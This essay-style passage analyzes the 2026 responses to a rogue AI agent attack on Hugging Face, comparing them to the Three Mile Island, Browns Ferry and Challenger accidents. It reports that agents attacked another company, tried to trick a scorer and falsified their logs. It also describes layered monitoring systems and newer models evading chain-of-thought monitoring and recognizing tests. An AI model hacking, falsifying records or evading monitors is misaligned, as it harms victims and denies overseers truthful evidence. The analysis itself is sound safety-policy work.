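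This is the closest parallel in 2026 to the return of PRA, although nobody had rejected safety cases before the accident. In March, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still described the debate over safety cases for frontier AI as nascent. The break-in probably hastened the adoption of a young method.

Safety cases are also less developed than PRA was in 1979. OpenAI calls them "an aspirational north star" and concedes that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Rasmussen's team, by contrast, had produced a complete study that others could criticize. A safety case also only organizes evidence, so it cannot help a company that has no good evidence that its model will behave safely.

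### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check themselves. In debate, one proposed method, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges which is right. The July attack showed that supervisors need some kind of help, because no one could read 70,000 messages as they appeared. Even the investigators used an automated classifier to sort the messages, and found it especially unreliable at distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs.

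Of the responses, OpenAI's expanded monitoring comes closest to scalable oversight. Its first layer looks for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. Other AI models then examine the model's reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can read the full record and decide whether to call a person. This fits a broad definition of scalable oversight, but the system looks for misconduct. It does not help a person judge whether difficult research is correct, which is the problem debate addresses.

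No developer is known to have adopted debate or a similar training method because of the 2026 incidents. Companies publish only part of what they do, so this is weak evidence that none did, but it is what one would expect if Browns Ferry is a guide. OpenAI could extend monitors and strengthen containment immediately, whereas research on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors had not produced a method ready to use.

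The available monitors may also become less useful. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied how well models reason without writing their steps down and how well they control what they write. Models that predict text better tended to reason better without written steps. Reinforcement learning and training on other models' output could increase a model's control over the steps it did write. Both are imperfect measures, but the team concluded that more intelligent models would be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. The paper calls monitorability a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases.

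OpenAI's newer models fit this forecast. In one internal test of computer use, misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4 percent with GPT-6 Astra, which would still mean about 340 misaligned outcomes in 10,000 similar tasks. Astra's written reasoning was also harder to monitor. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the November version of Astra evaded such monitoring even better in some tests. That version also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, which makes a low rate of bad behavior in tests harder to interpret.

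### What governments and the industry did

On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable. It could still help a method like safety cases, since an auditor needs a written claim to check, but a company could ignore the auditor's conclusion without legal penalty under the accord.

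Officials also opened investigations. The Federal Trade Commission was examining OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies by September, but Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the July attack, so the attack cannot have prompted it. Senator Josh Hawley's investigation, which Axios covered in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, was a direct response to the attack.

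California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face hack. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents and the "predictable result" of a culture at OpenAI that put growth ahead of safety. Bonk (2026), in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, quotes the state's allegation that the company built agents without the necessary "safeguards and monitoring." Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI company had identified.

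Lieu and a colleague in Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act. According to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, the bill would require large developers to be able to shut down a model or cut off customers on request or in a crisis, with fines of around $20 million a day. Like the fire rules that followed Browns Ferry, the bill is simple, and officials could test compliance by ordering a drill.

Hugging Face had defended itself against the attack with a Chinese open-weight model because the leading American models refused requests that looked too much like hacking. Within a week of OpenAI's announcement, Nvidia was leading a coalition to develop open tools for cyberdefense, and dozens of companies had urged the government not to ban open-weight models. *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thought existing cybersecurity laws were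 probably enough. Public Citizen argued in *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work* that the attack proved voluntary efforts could not replace government rules.

### The six conditions applied to AI

The comparison of Three Mile Island with Browns Ferry and Challenger suggested that a neglected method is most likely to return if its findings match the accident. AI researchers had warned for years that agents might pursue goals nobody intended, and the July attack fit that warning. But the warning did not come from a safety case, and no safety case is known to have predicted how the attack would unfold. The Reactor Safety Study had come closer to predicting Three Mile Island. The attack gave safety researchers in general more credibility, but that is a weaker reason to choose one of their methods over another.

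Another condition was that the method survive any official rejection, as PRA did in 1979. Safety cases suffered no comparable setback. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge comes closer, but it removed only the company's obligation to pause, so the company could still pause in the summer. Anyone can still develop debate and similar methods, so their lack of adoption in 2026 does not mean they have died out.

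Trained people were available too. METR and Redwood could send investigators to OpenAI at short notice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September. The increase came from new hires and researchers who changed fields, and it accelerated after July. This is an advantage over NASA in 1986, although researchers new to safety may need time to become as useful as the veterans around Saul Levine.

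The inquiries had less authority than those after Three Mile Island. Wijk and colleagues could not compel testimony or order changes, and their work did not cover planned remedies. Critics quoted by Common Dreams wanted a deeper official investigation and warned that only luck had limited the harm so far. A court could force OpenAI to release documents and change its practices, but lawsuits are slow, and a judge may have little reason to prefer one technical method over another. Reporting rules would help future inquiries. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that European law made the July attack reportable but might not cover the next one.

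Investigators could reconstruct the July attack well because they had transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and because the damage was limited enough for both companies to keep working and cooperate. But the agents also tried falsifying their records, and succeeded in parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. These changes were small and aimed at the automated scorer, not at people. Operators at Three Mile Island misread their instruments, but nobody was falsifying the readings. If future models can hide their reasoning or alter their records more effectively, investigators may find several plausible causes for an accident and have no way to choose among them.

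Of the six conditions, financial savings is the one AI meets least well. PRA saved utilities money, whereas OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. OpenAI's two pauses in August and September lasted 25 days in all, about a fifth of the four-month lead over open-weight models that Mozilla estimated. The company probably lost less time than that, because each pause covered only some of its work, but a rival that did not pause would still have gained time.

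Shared rules could remove this disadvantage. By December 1 OpenAI had proposed that all developers show their safeguards work before crossing agreed limits on capability, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary by the site ai-today.org. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal did not specify the threshold or the test. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that he thought many of the companies' safety concerns were genuine, but that the companies also had a commercial interest in rules that would hold back cheaper competitors.

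A safety method can also pay for itself by preventing losses. Business customers may hesitate to trust a company whose agents have attacked someone else, and California is asking for profits as well as reforms. If the state wins, developers will have a financial reason to keep better evidence of safety. However, buying more security might be cheaper for them than developing a new way to supervise their models.
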